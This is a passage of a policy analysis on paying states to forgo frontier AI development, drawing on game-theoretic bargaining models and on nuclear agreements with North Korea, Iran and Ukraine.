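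A self-enforcing agreement makes cooperation possible but not certain. In Gan's model of a two-country halt, racing remains a stable outcome even when monitoring is good enough to support cooperation, because neither country wants to be the only one to stop. Diplomats still have to convince each side that the other will comply.

### Models of deals with would-be nuclear states

A state that could build nuclear weapons has an option similar to the one a state gives up when it forgoes frontier AI. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models a state that can pay to build the weapons and a rival that can offer it concessions. The state doesn't build if the rival can credibly threaten a preventive war or if building costs too much. Otherwise, the rival makes concessions in proportion to what the weapons would be worth, and they hold because the state would start building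 if the concessions stopped. *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Game Theory 101's summary of the argument, notes that the rival needn't concede anything while building is too expensive, which matches the years without payments in the AI schedule.

The cost of building also determines how much the two sides can gain from a deal. In *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, the rival also benefits each time the other state refrains from building. Because that state saves the cost of building, the rival can offer terms that are better for both than those they would reach after it built. But if building becomes too cheap, the state can demand so much that the rival no longer wants to pay. A deal therefore requires a cost low enough to make the threat to build believable, but high enough that the state would rather not build.

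In the AI example the saved cost is *K*, which falls to $0.05 billion by year 5. If a breach would cost the paying states $10 billion, exactly what the forgoing state would gain, they would then have almost no reason to prefer paying. If it would cost them $30 billion, perhaps because they fear an accident with the new system, they could pay in full and still be much better off. As costs fall, deals therefore depend more on a breach costing the paying states more than the forgoing state would gain. A dispute over military advantage alone may not meet that condition.

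Making the option more expensive can help both sides. *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Stanford FSI's announcement of a talk by Spaniel, says that states sometimes benefit directly from raising the cost of their own nuclear option. If the forgoing state in the example gave up facilities that would always cost at least $3 billion to replace, the long-run payment it receives could fall from $0.50 billion to $0.35 billion a year, but it might get a deal that the paying states would otherwise have refused.

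In Bas and Coe's (2018) theory, states can reach a deal early, when a nuclear programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but rarely in between. An early deal relies on the threat of sanctions, while a late one relies on the threat of immediate conflict and has to be more generous. A state that expects a generous late deal will therefore refuse an early one and keep building. In an earlier paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the programme advances by chance while the state works on it, and the rival sees only part of that progress.

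*Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) studies conventional weapons, where a state grows stronger through many small investments. Each year, its rival can either make the smallest concession that avoids war while the state keeps arming, or offer more if the state stops arming. The paper calls the second option a grand bargain. If the rival cuts its offer, the state resumes arming. If the state arms anyway, the rival goes to war, but this threat is believable only when many further shifts in power still lie ahead. In the AI case, the threat to stop paying is easier to believe, because carrying it out saves money.

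The same study gives a reason not to rely too heavily on Powell's prediction of war. In large comparisons across countries, rapid growth in power explains little about when wars start. Even the strongest result Frendem and colleagues discuss accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

| Model | What changes over time | What keeps the state from breaking a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Powell | Relative power, sometimes whatever the states do | Possibly nothing, if the shift is large and fast |
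| Ray | Rewards, while the gain from breaking the deal doesn't rise with time | Rewards still to come |
| Spaniel | Power, if the state pays to build | Continuing concessions |
| Bas and Coe | The programme's progress, partly by chance | Sanctions early, conflict late |
| Frendem and colleagues | Power, one step each time the state pays to arm | A generous repeated offer and the threat of war |

A state that forgoes AI still comes closer to frontier capability every year because chips and methods improve elsewhere, whereas in most of the weapons models a state comes closer to the weapon by working on it. In Bas and Coe's terms, the state moves from an early deal to a late one while keeping its promise. Sanctions and modest benefits that were enough at signing may be too weak four years later, even if inspectors have never found a violation.

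The payment schedule gives states less reason to hold out for a late deal. In year 3.8, the agreement is worth $9.7 billion both to a state that signed at the start and to one that waited until then to sign. But this works only if the paying states can resist offering late signatories better terms.

### When the paying states stop paying

The state that holds back has to trust a promise with no end date. A new government may cancel the payments, or the paying states may decide that their partner is no longer a threat. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models this second danger as a race between a leader and a laggard. Both want to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, and their research may cause accidents that harm both.

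If the leader keeps paying the laggard not to do research, the gap between them grows. The leader becomes willing to pay less, and eventually the laggard is so far behind that the leader can stop paying without setting off a race. The laggard foresees this and would resume research just before that point. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the agreement fails from the first day. In the model, this happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away.

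Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share knowledge instead. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the laggard stays the same distance behind and can still threaten to race. If either side breaks the arrangement, both start racing. In one example, the arrangement works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. In other examples, payments work but sharing does not.

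Their model holds the cost of research constant. Falling costs weaken their argument against payments when the paying states are worried about a fixed capability. The laggard's threat to match the leader weakens as the gap grows, but its threat to build something like the cyber capabilities of an older frontier model gets stronger as costs fall. The paying states therefore have reason to keep paying for restraint at that level, unless better defences make the capability harmless. The unravelling argument remains serious for a power like China, whose most valuable option is probably parity with the leader.

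The forgoing state also has some protection, since it can develop the capability if the payments stop. If it could still gain the full value, even a 10% chance of default each year wouldn't raise the payment it needs. But if it could recover only half, because its engineers had left or its rivals had improved their defences, the long-run payment would have to double to $1.0 billion a year at the same risk of default. This gives a cautious state another reason to keep its engineers and data centres.

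The paying states might also find a cheaper way to remove the threat. Powell describes states that go to war because deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the danger once. A government that expects to pay $8.0 billion in present value might consider sabotaging a few data centres instead, especially if it thought it could avoid retaliation.

Concern for their reputation could keep the paying states from defaulting. Ray considers an employer who could dismiss a worker just before the promised rewards fall due and hire another. If replacement were free, efficient contracts could not defer rewards. Deferred rewards survive if replacement is costly or if other workers see what happened and refuse to trust the employer. The paying states can't replace one country's restraint with another's, and if several countries have signed similar agreements, cheating one could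 lose them the cooperation of all. This protection is weaker if the paying states can claim they defaulted in response to a violation that outsiders cannot check.

### More states with something to sell

As the capability gets cheaper, more states can credibly threaten to develop it. In a hypothetical case, the capability is worth $10 billion to each of two states, $1 billion to each of ten others and $0.1 billion to each of another fifty. All face the same catch-up cost, and the paying states offer each one the cheapest stream of payments that would keep it compliant. Payments to the ten start in year 5.3, and payments to the fifty start in year 6.9.

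| Years after signing | States receiving payments | Total payments ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 62 | 1.49 |
| Long run | 62 | 1.75 |

The bill grows much more slowly than the number of states, because latecomers are mostly the states that value the capability least. Each of the fifty eventually receives $5 million a year, which may well be less than it costs to inspect them. But a small state could do as much damage as a large one, and with more states the agreement has more chances to fail. If each state has an independent 1% chance per year of breaking its promise for reasons outside the model, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 2% with two states and 46% with 62. If a state that broke its promise published the weights of its AI model, paying all the others would achieve very little.

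The paying states could threaten some countries instead of compensating everyone. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers had to collude to coerce some states into complying with the nuclear nonproliferation regime, and that this was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily under a grand bargain. Combining payments and threats in a similar way for AI would require the United States and China to act together, and terms generous enough to keep the number of holdouts small.

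Compensation may encourage a state to build up its capability so that others will pay it to stop, as in Bas and Coe's theory. Falling costs reduce one part of this incentive. If the state in the example cut its catch-up cost by 90% before signing, the fair price would rise only from $8.0 billion to $8.6 billion, because the cost was about to fall anyway. A programme to achieve that cut would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $0.6 billion.

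A state that could be paid for restraint can gain more by making others believe that it values the capability highly. Nobody can directly observe that value, *B*, and a half-built data centre is better evidence of intent than a speech. If the paying states raised their estimate of *B* from $10 billion to $20 billion, the fair price would more than double. They could discourage bluffing by basing payments on population or national income and ignoring anything built after a cut-off date, but this would pay some states too much and leave others with a reason to break the agreement.

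### Payment in chips, know-how or access

Benefits that help the recipient develop AI can undermine the promise they are meant to support. In year 5 the schedule provides $0.42 billion, nearly eight times the remaining catch-up cost. If the paying states delivered that as chips, the recipient could use a single year's benefit to break the agreement. If they paid cash, the recipient would first have to find a seller, which would give others a chance to notice.

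Training and technical advice also reduce the cost of catching up. If they halved it at signing, the state's best date to renege would come about six months earlier if costs fall by a factor of 4.5 a year, and 1.7 years earlier if they fall by a factor of 1.5. The fair price would rise by $0.2 billion in the faster case and $0.5 billion in the slower one. The higher price matters much less than the shorter warning, especially if a lack of chips or experienced engineers had held the state back.

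This conflicts with Stafford and Trager's proposal, in which shared knowledge is useful because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten the leader. The proposal may suit a leader that worries mainly about losing a race to a more distant breakthrough. But if the leader wants to keep others from reaching today's frontier, sharing the knowledge needed to get there makes the problem worse. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could share everything discovered before a certain date, which would limit what the recipient learns about newer systems.

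Access to a model on the provider's computers avoids much of this conflict, because the provider can withdraw it. Under one-sided restraint, the model also improves as the frontier advances. Suppose access is worth $0.8 billion a year to the forgoing state, while a model it developed itself would be worth $0.5 billion a year, which is 5% interest on *B* = $10 billion. If both models serve the same purposes, a state that reneges would replace the better model with a worse one. Access alone could then be enough compensation, and serving the model may cost the provider much less than $0.8 billion a year.

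Offering access to hosted models works less well for military and intelligence uses, because few governments would send secret questions to another country's computers. Under a general halt, hosted models stop improving too. A state that copied the frozen frontier would then lose little if its access were withdrawn, because its own model would be at least as good. Even under one-sided restraint, access is worth only as much as the hosted models' advantage over the best free alternative.

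Providers may also hesitate to share. Dennis and colleagues expect companies to resist sharing valuable resources or profits, and governments to be reluctant to share strategically important models. They note that a government with geopolitical aims may welcome the influence it gains over a dependent recipient. A treaty could reassure recipients by limiting the reasons for cutting off access and requiring an outside body to confirm a breach first, but this would slow the response to a real breach.

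### Deposits and reviews

A one-off payment can continue to discourage reneging if a third party holds the money. Suppose the paying states deposit $8.0 billion at signing. At 5% interest, the deposit grows to $9.7 billion by year 3.8, exactly what the forgoing state would gain by reneging. From then on, the third party can pay out the scheduled amounts while the balance rises slowly towards $10 billion. The forgoing state loses its claim to the balance if it breaks its promise, and the paying states can't save money by stopping early because they have already paid.

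Someone still has to decide whether a breach has occurred. If the paying states get their money back after a breach, they have a reason to accuse an honest partner. The holder could instead divide a forfeited deposit among the other states that have kept their promises, but those states would then want accusations to succeed. The holder also has to be independent. Banks obey the government of the country where they operate, so a deposit in New York would reassure few governments that worried about American pressure. Several holders in different countries would be safer, but all would have to accept the same finding before the forgoing state lost its money.

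A deposit doesn't protect either side from errors in the forecast. If the parties had planned for the slower decline and deposited $5.1 billion, the balance in year 3.8 would be $6.2 billion. If the cost instead fell by a factor of 4.5 a year, the state could gain $3.5 billion more by reneging than it would lose. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every year, would let the parties measure the cost again and top up the deposit.

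Reviews can weaken the agreement. Ray notes that rewards no longer shift to later dates if the stronger party can use its bargaining power afresh in every period. A state that has waited almost four years for its first payment would have good reason to fear a review that reopens the bargaining. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the formula at signing and letting reviews update only the cost estimates that go into it.

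A simpler remedy is to pay $0.5 billion a year from the first day. The remaining payments would then always be worth $10 billion, which is more than the state could gain however quickly the cost fell. This adds $2.0 billion to the $8.0 billion price at signing, but negotiators would not have to predict progress in chips and methods. They would still have to agree on *B*. If a new use raised it to $40 billion, the long-run payment would have to rise to $2.0 billion a year, and the forgoing state would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the new use's value.

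Payments tied to AI milestones, such as the first model that passes an agreed test, could follow changes in value more closely, but the parties would have to agree on tests whose results developers couldn't easily manipulate. A fixed expiry date would limit the total cost, but the remaining payments would dwindle to nothing as the date approached, so the state would want to renege before then unless a large final payment was due on that date.

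## What nuclear bargains show

Nobody has yet compensated a state for forgoing frontier AI, but governments have several times compensated states for giving up nuclear weapons or the means of making them. These bargains are the closest available test of whether a promise of restraint fails once the forgone capability gets cheaper. North Korea and Ukraine accepted such bargains in 1994, and Iran did in 2015. All three went badly, though falling costs explain less of this than one might expect from the AI calculations.

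### How far enrichment became easier

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or uranium in which about 90% of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, and raising that share (enrichment) was once a huge industrial task. The American wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to MIT nuclear scientist Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

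A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning uranium gas in a tube so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp thought it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

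*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, an early study by Union Carbide, a contractor of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had already found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant.

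The Oak Ridge plant cost about $500 million, or roughly $6.6 billion in 2014 prices. A fall from there to $20 million over 69 years is about 8% a year, which overstates the decline because Oak Ridge was much larger than the $20 million plant Kemp describes. A large part of the decline came from one invention. Kemp wrote in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) that the technology has stood still since then while states' own industrial abilities have grown. A state that promised restraint in the 1990s therefore didn't face a cost that fell steeply every year, though the cost could drop suddenly if somebody sold it the designs.

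Cheap uranium enrichment has not led to a rush to build nuclear weapons. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of weapons. He attributes this to their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, the lack of a serious threat, and a widespread belief that responsible states don't build nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 countries could build them, but only nine have. A low catch-up cost is not enough to make a state want a capability. For most of these countries, the penalties for building a bomb probably outweighed its value.

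### North Korea's freeze and the way around it

In early 1994, North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for extracting plutonium from its used fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. According to *The United States, North Korea, and the End* (Pollack, 2003), the Clinton administration reportedly planned an air attack on the site, although its officials assumed that this would start a full-scale war. Instead, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October.

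North Korea froze the reactors and the plutonium plant. In return, an American-led consortium called KEDO was to build two reactors less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. KEDO would also supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The United States promised formal assurances against nuclear attack and a gradual move towards normal relations.

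North Korea was therefore to be compensated over time, with the most valuable part due late. It would receive the key nuclear components only after inspectors had accounted for its past plutonium production, and it had to dismantle its old facilities before the second new reactor was complete. These terms resemble the delayed compensation that would suit an AI agreement. But KEDO broke ground only in August 2001, and the first reactor was unlikely to work before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. If anything, the agreement's failure therefore exposes a weakness of late compensation rather than of one-off compensation, since the recipient can't easily tell whether the other side is slow or will never deliver.

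The freeze did stop plutonium production. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, thought that North Korea might otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. But the Agreed Framework covered uranium enrichment only by referring to a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced it. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, later said that his team had expected any cheating to involve centrifuges. Squassoni (2006), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, quotes him as saying that they left this gap because they "did not think it was negotiable".

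North Korea got help with enrichment from Pakistan. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for the European enrichment company Urenco, and later sold equipment to Iran and Libya. North Korea had begun its own enrichment research in the late 1980s and run into difficulties, but according to Heinonen (2020), it made much better progress after Pakistan provided two dozen centrifuges in 1997. Squassoni suggests that Pakistan, which was short of cash, may have traded the technology for North Korean missiles. Pakistan's government at first denied any transfer, and President Musharraf admitted it only in his 2006 memoirs.

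In 2004, the CIA thought North Korea had probably received a package like the one Libya bought for more than $60 million, according to a New York Times report relayed in Dawn's *Classified US report on KRL*. That was about the cost of one year's fuel deliveries at the oil prices of the time. The centrifuges were old designs, but catching up had become less expensive for North Korea because it had found a seller. Better enforcement of export controls might have stopped or delayed the sale, but such enforcement does much less against a general improvement in methods that anyone can read about.

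The agreement broke down quickly. In October 2002, an American envoy, James Kelly, told North Korean officials that Washington knew of a secret enrichment programme. American officials said that a senior North Korean admitted to it, but North Korea denied this, and in January 2004 it still denied having any such programme. KEDO stopped the oil deliveries in November 2002. North Korea then announced that it would restart the frozen facilities, expelled the inspectors and withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

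President Bush said that the United States had honoured the agreement while North Korea secretly enriched uranium. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, North Korea cooperated whenever Washington did and retaliated whenever Washington reneged. The timing can support either account. North Korea became interested in enrichment before the agreement, which suggests it intended to cheat, but it made its large purchases after the reactors had fallen behind schedule.

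Leadership had also changed in the United States. In March 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the new administration was ready to resume missile talks, and Bush contradicted him the next day. Another article from the Arms Control Association describes officials who wanted to leave the agreement and pursue regime change. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for". North Korea's government also had reason to think that the threat to it had grown. Bush named the country as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and a leaked Pentagon review listed it as a possible target for nuclear weapons.

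Pollack's account fits these facts best. He thinks that by 2002 neither government saw much reason to keep the agreement, and that the intelligence gave both a way out. The enrichment programme was a real evasion, but the CIA believed the plant was at least three years from operating. The cheaper enrichment route helped to end the agreement, and with it the freeze on the older plutonium route. North Korea then used plutonium in its first bomb, which it tested in October 2006.

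### Iran's shrinking breakout time

The 2015 agreement with Iran was built around a number much like the response window for AI. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, once it decided to:

*breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)*

Making one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, was based on one of Khan's designs and produced a little under one unit a year. The agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1s for ten years, which by this formula gives a breakout time of about 13 months. Before the agreement, American officials had estimated the breakout time at two to three months.

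Stockpiles of enriched uranium also matter, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade happens in the early stages. About 2,000 basic centrifuges fed with reactor-grade uranium could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for roughly three bombs a year. The Iran nuclear deal therefore limited the country's stockpile for 15 years to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%.

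A better centrifuge shortens the breakout time, just as a better training method cuts the compute an AI project needs. If each of the 5,060 machines had produced five times as much, the breakout time would have fallen from 13 months to under three. The agreement therefore limited research. For the first eight and a half years Iran could test its advanced centrifuges only singly or in small groups, and for ten years it couldn't accumulate enriched uranium from them. These limits are a closer precedent for restricting AI research than the American secrecy laws of the 1940s, because they were meant to stop a permitted technology from improving too fast. They were also much easier to check, since engineers can't find out how well a centrifuge separates uranium without running it on uranium, and inspectors could count the machines.

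Everyone knew that the agreement's limits would expire. In April 2015, President Obama acknowledged that by about the thirteenth year advanced centrifuges might reduce the breakout time almost to zero. Supporters replied that the ban on weapons and some of the inspections would be permanent, and that more than a decade of delay was worth having. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, he cited the expiry dates, along with Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. The expected fall in the catch-up cost thus damaged the agreement by making it look like a bad deal for the United States, which was offering benefits in exchange for restraint. The models of reneging don't capture this effect because they cover only the decisions of the party that accepted the limits.

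A bomb had become hardly any easier for Iran to build by then. Its breakout time was still about a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. Iran had already recovered tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets, which nobody could take back, yet it stayed within the limits until mid-2019. It probably did so for the continuing benefit of sanctions relief, which Trump had ended a year earlier. Hassan Rouhani was president both when Iran accepted the limits and when it began to exceed them, so a change of leadership in Tehran can't explain the decision.

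Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, collapsed only after the nuclear agreement failed. Iran installed advanced centrifuges and began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Returning to the old limits would not have fully restored the earlier breakout time, because Iran's engineers had learned to build better centrifuges.

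Since then, events have mostly involved force. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all its enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition nobody outside Iran knows, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). That October, after international sanctions had returned, Iran declared the 2015 agreement over, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). Another war began on 28 February 2026.

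By November 2026, inspectors had been able to visit only one Iranian nuclear site, the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA can't say where this uranium is now. That doesn't prove Iran has diverted it. Iran denies wanting a bomb but refuses to send the material abroad. The bombing made enrichment more expensive for Iran and ended most of the inspectors' access.

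### Ukraine after disarmament

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine couldn't readily use them because Moscow still controlled the launch codes. In 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the NPT. It received fuel for its power reactors, relief from energy debts and American money for dismantling missiles and silos. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996.

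The material compensation was largely one-off, and most of it arrived within a few years. The assurances had no end date, but nothing enforced them. The signatories had to consult one another if a dispute arose, and to go to the UN Security Council if someone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Russia, which has a veto there, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

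The simple calculation implies that Ukraine should then have reneged. It had already been compensated, the threat had become extreme, and one of the guarantors had broken its commitments. It also had uranium mines, reactor engineers and a missile industry. Ukraine's leaders evidently still saw some value in the option. In October 2024, President Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance, before adding that it wasn't preparing to build any.

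The cost of enrichment was probably not what kept Ukraine from building nuclear weapons. Even with a cheap centrifuge plant, a usable weapon would have taken years, and Russia would have had strong reason to bomb the project. Ukraine would also have risked losing the Western weapons and money it depended on. This aid worked rather like continuing compensation, although it was not part of the 1994 bargain. Ukraine's restraint is therefore weak evidence that a one-off payment can secure a lasting promise. It more strongly suggests that a state may keep its promise for reasons unrelated to the original payment.

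Ukraine's leadership changed several times without the country starting a nuclear weapons programme. The decisive change was in how Russia, one of its guarantors, behaved, and other governments have noticed. In 2014, Kemp listed the situation in Ukraine among the events that might lead states to rethink the value of nuclear weapons. It is impossible to know whether nuclear weapons would have deterred Russia, given how little control Ukraine had over them. A government that considers giving up frontier AI in return for protection will probably ask what the protector would lose by breaking its promise.

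### Where the comparison stops

The cost of the forgone capability hardly fell during these agreements, except where a state found a supplier or the limits on its research had already collapsed. If the cost of enrichment fell 8% a year, it would have dropped by about half over the eight years of the Agreed Framework. Over the same period, chips improving at 1.5 times a year would cut the cost of a training run about 26-fold, before any gain from better methods. The nuclear cases therefore barely test the mechanism that matters most for AI, in which falling costs increase the incentive to abandon restraint. They show that changes of government and unreliable payers can ruin an agreement even when costs are nearly stable. An AI agreement would face the same dangers as well as a much steeper fall in cost.

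Software also spreads more easily than centrifuges. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and didn't test a complete group of 164 machines until 2006. Libya bought a whole package and never got a plant running, which Kemp attributes to its political and bureaucratic institutions. A state that obtains the weights of a strong model can run it the same day if it has the chips. Training a new model still takes an organisation that can manage research, so a state with institutions like Libya's would struggle to do it. But bombing a data centre wouldn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

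Chips also differ from centrifuges in their civilian uses. Most countries with nuclear power can buy enriched fuel abroad and lose little by having no enrichment plant of their own, so a state that insists on building one attracts suspicion. Chips are useful to almost every industry, so a ban on them would be far more expensive than a ban on centrifuges, and a large order doesn't reveal much about a government's intentions. Their broad usefulness partly helps the paying states, since access to computing power is a more valuable reward than fuel oil.

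Finally, a bomb requires a known quantity of a rare material. Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium and calculate how much is missing, which let negotiators estimate Iran's breakout time. An AI project doesn't have to produce any comparable material. Training compute is the closest substitute, but it leaves no stock to weigh afterwards, and the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling. AI projects also have no clear end point. Stafford and Trager point out that almost building a nuclear weapon has little value, whereas AI research brings benefits along the way. If other governments stop a state halfway through an AI project, the state may still keep a better model than it had before, so it has some reason to start even if it expects them to catch it.
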